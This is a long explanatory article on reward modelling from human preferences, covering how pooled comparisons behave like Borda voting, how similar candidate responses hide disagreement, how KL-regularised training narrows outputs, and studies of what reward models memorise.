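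How bad this is depends on what the developer wants. In that example, the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons if people choose noisily, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If they always pick what they value more, it beats each rival by two groups to one, which many people would consider a fair win. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring widely acceptable responses over those that a narrower majority strongly supports. The usual complaint is that this favours bland responses.

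A more serious problem arises when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the grant. Suppose that mentioning it is worth −1 point to each of these users, who make up 80% of the total, and 10 points to each of the other 20%. Mentioning it is better by an average of 1.2 points per user, but the reward model learns to score the response that does so 1.39 lower. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. Pooled training does rank responses by their average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. This is roughly what happens when annotators are only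 inconsistent, so the Borda result matters most where their tastes really differ.

The same paper includes an experiment on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts. One trained only on the helpfulness labels did so for 52.4%, and one trained on both, without information about which question each annotator had answered, did so for 25.1%. This intermediate result fits the theory, although almost any way of mixing the two sets of labels might have produced one.

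Real reward models only approximate a Borda count, because their scores all depend on the same weights and changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for a simple kind of reward model, this can even lead the model to rank a response above one that every annotator prefers. Replacing the labels with majority votes changes the rule to one that ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the necklace example, this ranks the short answer first again but discards the four dissenters' labels.

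Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method for training a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It is often likened to Borda voting, but Holliday and colleagues note that it violates a principle that the standard probabilistic version of Borda satisfies. Under this principle, an extra voter who ranks an option first should not reduce its chances. For all these methods, though, pooling the comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it. The scores also depend on how the developer sampled the responses and on the choice of loss.

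### Scalar rewards and general preference models

In some cases no set of scores can match what people chose. Suppose three equally large groups rank responses A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward model cannot score A above B, B above C and C above A, so it minimises its loss by giving all three the same score and predicting 50% for every pair. Its average loss is then 0.69 nats, which is higher than the 0.64 nats of entropy in people's choices for each pair.

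A general preference model avoids this by taking both responses as input and predicting which one people will prefer, without scoring either one separately, so it can predict two-thirds for all three pairs. Developers can use its predictions in Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a language model whose responses no rival would beat more than half the time. In the A, B and C example, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. In the necklace example, leaving aside any penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution is to give the short answer, however many padded copies of the long one are in the data.

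The main argument for keeping scalar rewards is that they need fewer labels. A score pools information across comparisons, so a judgement between A and B also helps estimate how A compares with C. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) consider a simple case with K responses and the same number of labels for every pair. The general model estimates each pair from that pair's labels alone, while the scalar model estimates each response from all K − 1 comparisons that involve it. The guaranteed limit on the worst error is larger for the general model, by a factor that grows with the square root of K. At 95% confidence, their formulas give a limit about 1.9 times as large for ten responses and 6 times as large for a hundred. Matching the scalar model's limit would take roughly 3.5 times as many labels for ten responses and 37 times as many for a hundred.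 Formenti and colleagues argue that this can leave general models with more errors for a language model to exploit.

Their calculation assumes that a true scalar reward exists, but the three groups in the A, B and C example have none. In that example, extra labels would never bring the scalar model's predictions closer to two-thirds. The calculation's general model also treats every pair as unrelated, whereas a neural network applies what it learns from one pair to similar ones, so the real difference in the number of labels needed is probably smaller. Since most prompts have only one labelled pair, few developers could tell from their data whether such cycles are common.

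Given the seven-to-three split, a general preference model would also predict 70% for the short necklace answer, whether all ten people mildly preferred it or three of them strongly disliked it.

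## How similar responses conceal disagreement

The calculations so far assume that annotators saw the answers they disagree about. But a language model usually writes the candidate responses that annotators choose between, and these may all be of the same kind.

A language model might offer the user who is struggling with a loss secular comfort 19 times in 20 and religious comfort the other time. If a developer samples two responses independently, only 9.5% of pairs will contain one religious and one secular answer. If the developer samples four, 19% of sets will include a religious answer. In the other 81%, people who wanted a religious answer have to pick a secular one, and the developer records that choice as their preference. Even if users are evenly split over religion, these labels will mostly reflect differences in wording and length. The reward model will still score religious answers,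 by extrapolating from the other pairs it trained on.

Low response entropy can therefore keep a conflict between people out of the data. Low entropy alone doesn't indicate conflict, since a language model's answers to a simple sum are also nearly alike and nobody wants a different one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare the problem to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit.

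### What people in five countries chose

Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a survey to measure the mismatch before collecting the Community Alignment dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them and picked one of four responses to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers curated the other three so that one was balanced and two expressed opposing values.

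For 70% of the prompts, those values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy). A choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. Participants' average scores clustered around the balanced position in every country, but a substantial share fell into each of the four quadrants.

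The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. GPT-4o judged where each answer stood relative to the balanced one. It was right 80–91% of the time when tested on the responses that participants had seen. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant, and they matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model result on both dimensions. It overstates the match in one respect, because it counts people who are more secular than any model as matched. But part of the spread in human scores is probably noise. Each participant made only about seven choices per dimension, if the prompts were evenly divided between the two. Someone who picked at random among the three curated responses would average 0.5, give or take 0.15, and could land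 in any quadrant. The survey therefore can't show exactly how many people have stable preferences that the models don't meet.

A count of what annotators would have seen is better evidence of concealment because it doesn't depend on the human scores. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that 60–80% of four-response sets from a model included no traditional or no survival-oriented response. Their averages across models suggest slightly higher figures, with 85% of sets lacking a traditional response and 70% lacking a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, which makes each word choice more random, did not reliably add more values. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

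### Asking for responses that differ

The models could write the missing answers but rarely did so by default. When a developer samples each response independently, the most likely kind tends to come up repeatedly. Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead propose negatively correlated (NC) sampling, in which one kind of response appearing in a set makes another of that kind less likely. They do this by asking one model, in a single prompt, for four responses "that represent diverse values".

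This raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither. If a model had the same small chance of writing a traditional response to every prompt, it would take about 23 independently sampled responses per set to reach 60%.

The researchers also tested whether training could teach models to prefer each of the four values, using the opening prompts from PRISM. They compared three sources of candidate responses: independent samples from one Llama model, the original PRISM responses from 21 models, and NC samples from the same Llama model. GPT-4o labelled the responses as an annotator who always favours one value would. The researchers used these labels to adapt two Llama models by four methods, including DPO, and then had GPT-4o compare the adapted models' answers with those of the original models.

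Models fine-tuned on independently sampled candidates won about half of these comparisons, so they had learned almost nothing about the value, while those fine-tuned on NC samples won about 70–90%. Fine-tuning on the original PRISM responses did no better than fine-tuning on independent samples from a single model, which suggests that using more models is a poor substitute for asking for varied responses.

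GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 86% of test comparisons for the first dimension and 78% for the second. GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the outcome, so the 70–90% may be too high, though the comparison between candidate sources is still fair. The results show that ordinary candidates can be too similar for a reward model to learn even a single, consistent preference from them. Each experiment had only one simulated annotator with one fixed value, so the results do not show what a reward model learns when real people want opposite things.

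NC sampling makes the disagreement in Community Alignment a poor guide to how often users disagree in everyday use. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four candidates came from NC sampling and the fourth was a default Llama response. People may well disagree more often over answers written to express different values than over the answers a chatbot normally gives.

### How preference training narrows responses

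Some of the similarity between responses may come from preference training itself. Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular answer to the user's loss and 40% prefer a religious one, and the language model starts out writing each kind half the time. A calibrated reward model, whose predictions match the real split, has a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. Researchers call the next stage KL-regularised training, because the average of its penalty for moving away from the starting model is β times a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The best solution has an exact formula:

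new odds = starting odds × e^(gap / β)

With β = 1, the new odds are 1.5 to 1, and the language model gives the secular answer 60% of the time, which matches people's preferences. With β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times as large, so the odds are 58 to 1 and the model gives that answer about 98% of the time. Response entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.12 bits, while the entropy of people's choices is still 0.97 bits.

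| Split among people | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 70–30 | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The table shows how often the language model gives the majority's answer, assuming equal starting odds and a perfectly calibrated reward model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme cases preference collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself causes this collapse, whichever algorithm the developer uses to optimise it. Because probability depends exponentially on reward, a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in probability, especially when β is low.

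The starting odds matter too, because if people are evenly divided, the gap is zero and the odds don't change, whatever the value of β. A language model that began by offering secular comfort 19 times in 20 will keep doing so, even though half its users want something else. GX-Chen and colleagues make this point about any two answers that earn the same reward. They propose raising the rewards of good but improbable answers, and report that this increased diversity without reducing quality.

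Real training may stop well short of the 98%. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the skew but can't remove it entirely, because the target itself is skewed. They also concede that reward models are often overconfident, in which case a larger β can help correct the scores.

Their own remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, so that the best solution reproduces the reward model's predicted split. The pure form sometimes produced nonsense, including a response that kept repeating the word "thank". Another version applied the bonus only to responses the starting model was reasonably likely to write. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for one language model and 41% for another.

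Matching the split is not obviously better for users, though. If the language model picks at random in a 60–40 ratio, it gives people the kind of answer they prefer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Always giving the majority's answer satisfies 60% of them, but the other 40% never get the kind they prefer.

Training also affects the next round of data collection. Before training, the language model gave each kind of answer half the time, so 88% of sets of four responses would have contained both. Once it gives the secular answer 98% of the time, only about 7% do. If the developer then collects new labels on the trained model's responses, annotators will rarely get a chance to show that they disagree.

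### A preference for the typical

Responses could also narrow without any majority against the rarer ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like what they have seen often and find easily processed statements more believable. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as

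reward = true quality + α × ln(probability of the response under the base model)

The base model is a language model before post-training, and its probabilities serve as a measure of how typical a text is. If training starts from this model, the best solution for two responses of equal true quality is

new odds = (starting odds)^γ, where γ = 1 + α / β

So any α above zero makes the more common response even more common. Suppose users are evenly divided over the two kinds of comfort, the starting odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the secular one, and α and β are both 0.1. Typicality bias would then shift annotators' choices only from 50–50 to 57–43. But γ is 2, so training would raise the odds to 361 to 1.

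To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer2 in which annotators rated correctness and helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, the response that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero.

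This is decent evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of how much collapse it causes. Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. The measurement also uses log probability per token (a token is a word or part of one), while the formula uses the probability of the whole response. With β at 0.1, putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives a γ of 6.7. If annotators respond to the average log probability per token instead, γ for a 100-token response is only about 1.06.

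The paper's remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time, and it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The technique is closely related to NC sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers in one prompt without probabilities, so the stated probabilities may add little.

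*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models prompts that called for an even choice among several options. More than 94% of calls returned the same option, a failure the paper traces to post-training. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared the similarity of models' outputs with that of the data they were meant to imitate, and found that some models' outputs were too diverse.

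### The dispute over how alike responses are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most prominent evidence that language models give similar answers. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Allen School, 2026). A critique from September 2026 disputes how much of the similarity is real convergence and whether the remedy has to come from training.

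Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended queries 50 times. The queries came from Infinity-Chat, their collection of real users' requests. They converted the responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have related content, and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a query had an average similarity above 0.8, while random pairs from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Average similarities between different models' responses were also high, at 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

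Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to that baseline. Randomly paired responses mostly answer different prompts, so any writer who stayed on topic would score above 0.2. They propose comparing responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor likening time to a river and one likening it to a thief.

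In responses that the original team shared, pairs constructed to differ in their ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the method used to separate the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original paper's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the stricter baseline explains part of the similarity, but a real effect remains.

Neither team has a human baseline, so nobody knows whether people's answers to these prompts would vary more. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small crowdsourced pilot but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

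The two papers also disagree about which metaphors models use for time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the responses formed just two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses from 15 models and had a language model label the metaphors. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and many other images appeared less often. The river also appeared in 90.2% of responses from 43 of the original paper's models, and weaving in only 3.3%.

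These counts refute the claim of two clusters, but the responses still varied little. The new responses that used a single metaphor had an entropy of 0.9 bits across all 15 models, equivalent to 1.86 equally common metaphors. However, time was an unusually favourable example for the original paper because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics in the reassessment.

Jiang and colleagues tested min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and found that 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to solve the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other methods, and that no one has shown that min-p increases variety.

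The critique reports an experiment with five rewordings of the metaphor prompt, one of which asked for something original that avoids clichés. All five increased variety as measured by embeddings. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, about twice as many responses could not be classified, and the experiment did not check whether quality suffered. The critique is right that the original evidence doesn't rule out prompting, but its own experiment is weak evidence that prompting fixes the lack of variety.

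NC sampling is a stronger example because the model writes four responses together and can avoid repeating itself, whereas responses to reworded prompts are still generated independently. However, Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured values rather than ideas.

Embedding similarity is a poor measure of whether candidate responses differ in ways that people care about, which is what matters for preference data. Users may disagree over a religious and a secular message of comfort that share most of their words, yet have no preference between two secular messages that are worded very differently. The count of missing values in the Community Alignment study is closer to what a developer needs to know, but it covers only two dimensions and leaves out verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

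## Measuring what a reward model memorises

Researchers separate memorising from generalising by comparing models trained on an example with models trained without it. The method comes from research on classifiers, which are models that sort examples into categories.

### Training with and without an example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation of an example's label as the probability that a model predicts the label after training on the whole dataset, minus the probability that it does so after training on everything except that example. Feldman treats a label as memorised if this difference exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5. The average difference over all examples should equal the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data, so a model that scores 95% on the training data and 70% on new data has an average memorisation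 of about 0.25.

Feldman used this definition to explain why accurate models memorise so much. Many datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of example, some of which appear only once. A single example doesn't show whether more of its kind will turn up later. Memorising it improves later predictions if they do, and does little harm otherwise. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples from a long-tailed distribution, where about 17% are the only one of their kind. An algorithm that didn't fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

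The argument depends on labels being mostly right. In Feldman's formula, the benefit of memorising a one-off example is proportional to how much more likely its recorded label is to be right than any other label. If people split evenly between the two necklace answers, neither is more likely to match the next person's choice, so memorising the label has no such benefit.

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) extended the definition to language models and named it counterfactual memorisation. Retraining a model once for every example would take far too much computation, and two training runs differ by chance even on identical data. So for each of three text collections, they trained 400 models on random quarters of the documents. For any document, they could then compare the roughly 100 models trained on it with the roughly 300 that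 were not. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65. Formulaic articles about stock options scored about 0.04, because models not trained on one such article had still trained on others almost identical to it.

Verhoeven and colleagues apply the method to preference pairs, using the probability that a reward model gives to the recorded choice:

TM = mean probability of the recorded choice, over reward models that trained on the pair

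TG = mean probability of the recorded choice, over reward models that did not

CM = TM − TG

TM stands for training memorisation, TG for test generalisation and CM for counterfactual memorisation. Suppose the only label on the necklace pair favours the short answer, while most other pairs favour long ones. Five reward models that never trained on the pair give the short answer probabilities of 0.30, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, so TG is their average, 0.35. Twenty models that trained on the pair give it an average probability of 0.90, which is TM. CM is the difference, 0.55, which is above Feldman's threshold. These figures and the other rows below are invented.

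| Pair | TM | TG | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short necklace answer chosen over the long one | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Full answer chosen over a blank one | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Blank answer chosen over a full one, by a misclick | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Clear answer chosen over a muddled one | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

CM is the same for the full answer, whose label the reward models predict easily, and the misclick, whose label they never learn. In the last row, training on the pair widens the reward gap from 1 to 3, which gives a CM of 0.22 even though every model could have ranked the two answers correctly without the pair. CM therefore counts both corrected mistakes and extra confidence as memorisation.

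### Reading a memorisation map

CM alone doesn't show how hard an example is to predict, so Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, plotted each example as a point, with TM on the horizontal axis and TG on the vertical axis. CM is zero on the diagonal and grows towards the bottom right corner. Examples at the top right are easy to predict with or without training on them, and those at the bottom left are hard either way. The top left is nearly empty because training on an example rarely makes it harder to predict.

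Each of their examples was a sentence paired with its translation. A word-for-word Dutch translation of an instruction about spreadsheet rows had a TM of 0.85 and a TG of 0.55. A translation that left out the adventure from a sentence about "our little adventure up in Alaska" had scores of 0.80 and 0.22, because the models could predict the omission only after training on it. A Dutch translation with "life" in place of "lie" had scores of 0.28 and 0.14, so the models had mostly failed to learn the error even after 100 passes through the data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues likewise found low CM for the hardest documents, because even the models that had trained on them predicted them badly.

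Examples with a high CM can be useful for training. When Dankers and colleagues removed groups of training examples, translation quality generally suffered most from losing those with high CM and least from losing those near the diagonal. But the same high-CM sentences were more likely to trigger hallucinations, which are translations unrelated to the source.

### How Verhoeven and colleagues trained their reward models

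Verhoeven and colleagues used 57,900 preference pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English-language part of Community Alignment, which covers about 770 users in India and the United States. They drew 25 subsets of each dataset so that every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five, then trained one reward model on each subset.

They kept each user's pairs together when assigning them to subsets, so that a reward model could not learn a person's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the rest. Each user was left out of five subsets. Random assignment would have left some users out of the same five, so they searched for an arrangement in which no two users were left out of more than three of the same subsets.

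Assigning whole users to training sets changes what CM measures. A reward model that wasn't trained on the necklace pair also wasn't trained on any of that annotator's other pairs, including those from later turns of the same conversation. CM therefore measures the gain from training on all of that person's pairs, which may be larger than the gain from the one pair. Verhoeven and colleagues reply that CM varies much more between one user's pairs than between users, so differences between people probably don't explain it. Even so, training on neighbouring turns could still contribute to a pair's CM.

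Verhoeven and colleagues started each reward model from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters. They trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adjusts a small set of added ones, here 22.5 million, or 2% of the total. They first trained the model for one pass to write the chosen responses, then for three passes as a reward model. One pass of reward training was best for held-out pairs, but they continued for two more to observe memorisation, as Dankers and colleagues had.

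*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes training reward models for the usual single pass because longer training could cause overfitting. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that memorisation grew steadily with the number of passes. The three passes therefore probably make memorisation look worse than it is in practice. LoRA has the opposite effect, since most of the research Verhoeven and colleagues cite finds that it leads to less memorisation than full training. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for reward models.

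Five held-out runs per pair is also very few. If a pair's probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of five runs has a standard error of 0.09, so a pair with a measured TG of 0.35 could easily have a true value of 0.25 or 0.45. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that rankings of documents by CM were unstable with a handful of models and levelled off only at around 100. Dankers and colleagues got consistent scores with fewer models, with a correlation of 0.94 between scores from two separate sets of 20. A single preference pair's position on the map is therefore uncertain, but an average over thousands of pairs is much steadier.

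To check whether model size affected the results, Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model, using eight runs with each pair and two without. The scores correlated strongly with those of the smaller model. The larger model memorised slightly more, as measured by TM, but its generalisation, measured by TG, hardly improved. This suggests that small differences in size matter little, but both models are tiny by current standards, and they draw no conclusions about models above ten billion parameters.

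On both maps, most pairs lie near the top right corner, and pairs with a high CM are rare.

### From scores to features

To find out what determines a pair's position, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features, including its length, the emotions it expresses and whether it complies with the request. They used other language models to annotate many of these features. For each pair, they took the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' features and added the datasets' information about the users, the conversations and the models that wrote the responses. They then trained a small neural network to predict TM, TG or CM from these inputs.

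R², the share of the variation between pairs that the predictions account for, was 0.56 for TM, 0.52 for TG and 0.39 for CM in PRISM, and 0.63, 0.38 and 0.33 respectively in Community Alignment. These figures are respectable, but about two-thirds of the variation in Community Alignment's CM is unexplained, some of which must be noise from having only five held-out runs.

They then used SHAP, a method from game theory, to divide each prediction among the features. If the network predicts a TM 0.10 above average for a pair, SHAP might credit 0.07 to the user margin, 0.05 to the models that wrote the responses and −0.02 to length. The table shows the average size of these credits, ignoring their sign, for the most important groups of features.

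| Feature group | PRISM: TM | TG | CM | Community Alignment: TM | TG | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| User margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| User characteristics | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

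SHAP explains the small network that predicts the scores, not the reward models themselves, and Verhoeven and colleagues stress that the results are associations. If the wordiest responses in PRISM mostly came from a few language models, for instance, SHAP's division of credit between length and authorship would be partly arbitrary. Showing that length itself matters would take a controlled change, such as lengthening a response while keeping everything else the same.

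The appendix also reports how well each group predicts the scores by itself, and these results sometimes differ sharply from the SHAP results. In PRISM, length and complexity rank third in SHAP credit for CM but have an R² of only 0.01 when used alone.

### Strong preferences and the margin in the loss

In PRISM, TM rises steeply with the user margin, the difference between the user's two scores. TG rises only about a third as fast, so CM rises too. In Community Alignment, the user margin is the strongest predictor of both TM and CM.

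Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. Ideally, in their view, a reward model would memorise only the difficult pairs. In their account, the models instead memorise pairs they already rank correctly, because widening the reward gap in those pairs is a safe way to lower the loss. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had described a similar pattern, in which training loss fell fastest on strong-preference pairs while loss on held-out data rose.

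The association is clear, but "misallocated" is debatable. A pair that is easy for a user with a strong preference may still be hard for the reward model. If TG barely depends on the margin, these pairs were about as hard as any others for reward models trained without them. Under Feldman's theory, a pair is worth memorising when its label is trustworthy but can't be predicted from the rest of the data. By contrast, a user who placed two responses two points apart on a 100-point slider may have had no real preference, and memorising that label would mostly store noise.

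The safe-gap explanation also fits the plain Bradley-Terry loss poorly, because that loss pushes hardest on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. Strong preferences in PRISM may be favoured instead because Verhoeven and colleagues put the user margin into the training loss.

The idea comes from *Llama 2*, whose annotators marked how much better the chosen response was. Its reward models trained on

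loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(gap − m))))

where m is larger for stronger preferences. Subtracting m means that the chosen response has to be further ahead before the loss becomes small. For PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues sorted the user margins into four equal groups and set m to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

This alone could produce higher TM for strong preferences. If training brings every pair down to the same loss of 0.13, a pair in the lowest group needs a gap of 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, while a pair in the highest group needs a gap of 3, which gives 0.95. The pair in the highest group then has higher TM only because the loss requires a wider gap.

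However, the appendix of *What do Reward Models Memorize?* prints the formula with a plus sign before the margin. The figures for a strong preference (m = 1) at a reward gap of 1 show that the sign makes a large difference.

| Margin term | Loss | Strength of the nudge | Gap needed for a loss of 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Subtracted, as in *Llama 2* | 0.69 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Added, as printed in the appendix | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1 |

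With a plus sign, narrower gaps would satisfy the loss for strong preferences. The link between margin and TM would then be more impressive, because it would have appeared despite the loss.

The plus is probably a misprint. The same printed formula subtracts the chosen response's score from itself, which cannot be right, and the surrounding text describes the margin values as matching those in *Llama 2*. Lambert also gives the formula with a minus. The software library used for the experiments has a built-in margin option, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* introduces it with the words "As in the Llama 2 paper". If the sign was in fact a minus, part of the PRISM result follows directly from the training loss. A rerun without the margin term would show how much. (Meta itself dropped the term for Llama 3, according to Lambert, because its benefit diminished as the models grew.)

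The margin term can't be the whole explanation, because Community Alignment shows the same association and its reward models apparently trained without one. The appendix states that training included a user margin because the dataset has no such scores, so a "not" seems to be missing. However, the association in Community Alignment could have another source. A small margin there reflects disagreement between users, and contradictory labels on identical text would lower TM for those pairs even without a margin term.

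The weak link between margin and TG may not be typical of reward models either. *Llama 2* reports accuracy on held-out pairs by strength of preference. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs where annotators called the chosen response significantly better, 67.5% for better, 60.9% for slightly better and 54.7% for negligibly better or unsure. That model was far larger and drew on a collection of nearly three million comparisons, so it could learn general rules from much more data. Even in PRISM, the user margin by itself accounts for 30% of the variation in TG, close to the 36% it accounts for in TM. Held-out performance may depend on the margin more than the SHAP credits suggest.

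### Familiar styles and recruitment waves

In PRISM, the identity of the language model that wrote each response receives the largest SHAP credit. The reward models never saw the language models' names, but a language model's style can reveal which one wrote a response. The reward models' average scores ranked PRISM's 21 language models in nearly the same order as the users' average scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.81 to 0.85.

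Sometimes a user chose the response from the model that was generally less popular. On such a pair, reward models did moderately worse than usual if they had trained on it and much worse if they had not. So the reward models appear to favour the styles of popular models by default and to memorise the exceptions.

Verhoeven and colleagues count this as an artefact of how the researchers built the dataset, since an author's identity isn't a reason to prefer an answer. But the popular models may have been popular because their answers were more accurate or better written, and those qualities are hard to separate from style in PRISM. A good test would be to leave one model's responses out of training. A reward model that had learned about quality should still rank them well.

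Independent evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond small reward models trained on PRISM. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found biases towards the styles of particular language models, along with persistent biases involving length and flattery. Their tests show which kinds of responses the models score higher, but not whether memorisation is the cause.

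Community Alignment's responses all come from one language model, so authorship can't play this role there. Verhoeven and colleagues instead report an artefact of recruitment. The second wave of recruitment supplied nearly all the users with at most a secondary education, and almost nobody else. These users make up about 14% of the sample, and the data can't separate the effect of their education from that of their recruitment.

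The reward models may have recognised these users from their prompts and choices, as Verhoeven and colleagues conclude, but a simpler possibility is that people in the second wave chose less consistently. Reward models would then predict their held-out choices badly and could improve only by memorising them one at a time, so CM would be high even if no reward model had recognised the group. Inconsistent labels would also explain why TM was lower for these users.

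### Length, compliance and the exceptions

Length and complexity matter more than twice as much for TG as for TM in PRISM. Reward models tend to rank a pair correctly when the chosen response is the longer or more complex one, whether or not they trained on that pair. When the chosen response is the shorter one, models that did not train on the pair tend to rank it wrongly, while models that did have learned it as an exception. Length has this effect even though PRISM limits responses to 50 words.

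Compliance works in much the same way. With or without training on the pair, reward models do best when the user chose a response that did as asked over one that did not, and worse when the user preferred a refusal. Disclaimers and remarks about being an AI raise CM when they appear only in the chosen response. Such a reward model would tend to favour compliance on a new prompt even where people want a refusal. The evidence on outright refusals is limited, though, because only 1.65% of PRISM pairs and about one in 10,000 Community Alignment pairs have a refusal on one side alone.

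For Verhoeven and colleagues, these patterns mean that reward models overgeneralise, applying simple rules about length and compliance where they don't belong. The scores show that the reward models use such rules, but not that they use them too much. Suppose users prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs and nothing else in the text helps to predict their choice. A perfectly calibrated reward model would give the longer response a probability of 0.6 on every new pair. If training then raises every recorded label to 0.9, the result is

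| Chosen response | TM | TG | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Shorter | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Choices of the shorter response need more memorising even though the rule about length is exactly as strong as it should be. To show that reward models overuse the rule, researchers would have to compare how often the models favour the longer response with how often users do. Fein and colleagues found that length bias persists in much better reward models, which is therefore stronger evidence of overuse than the CM scores.

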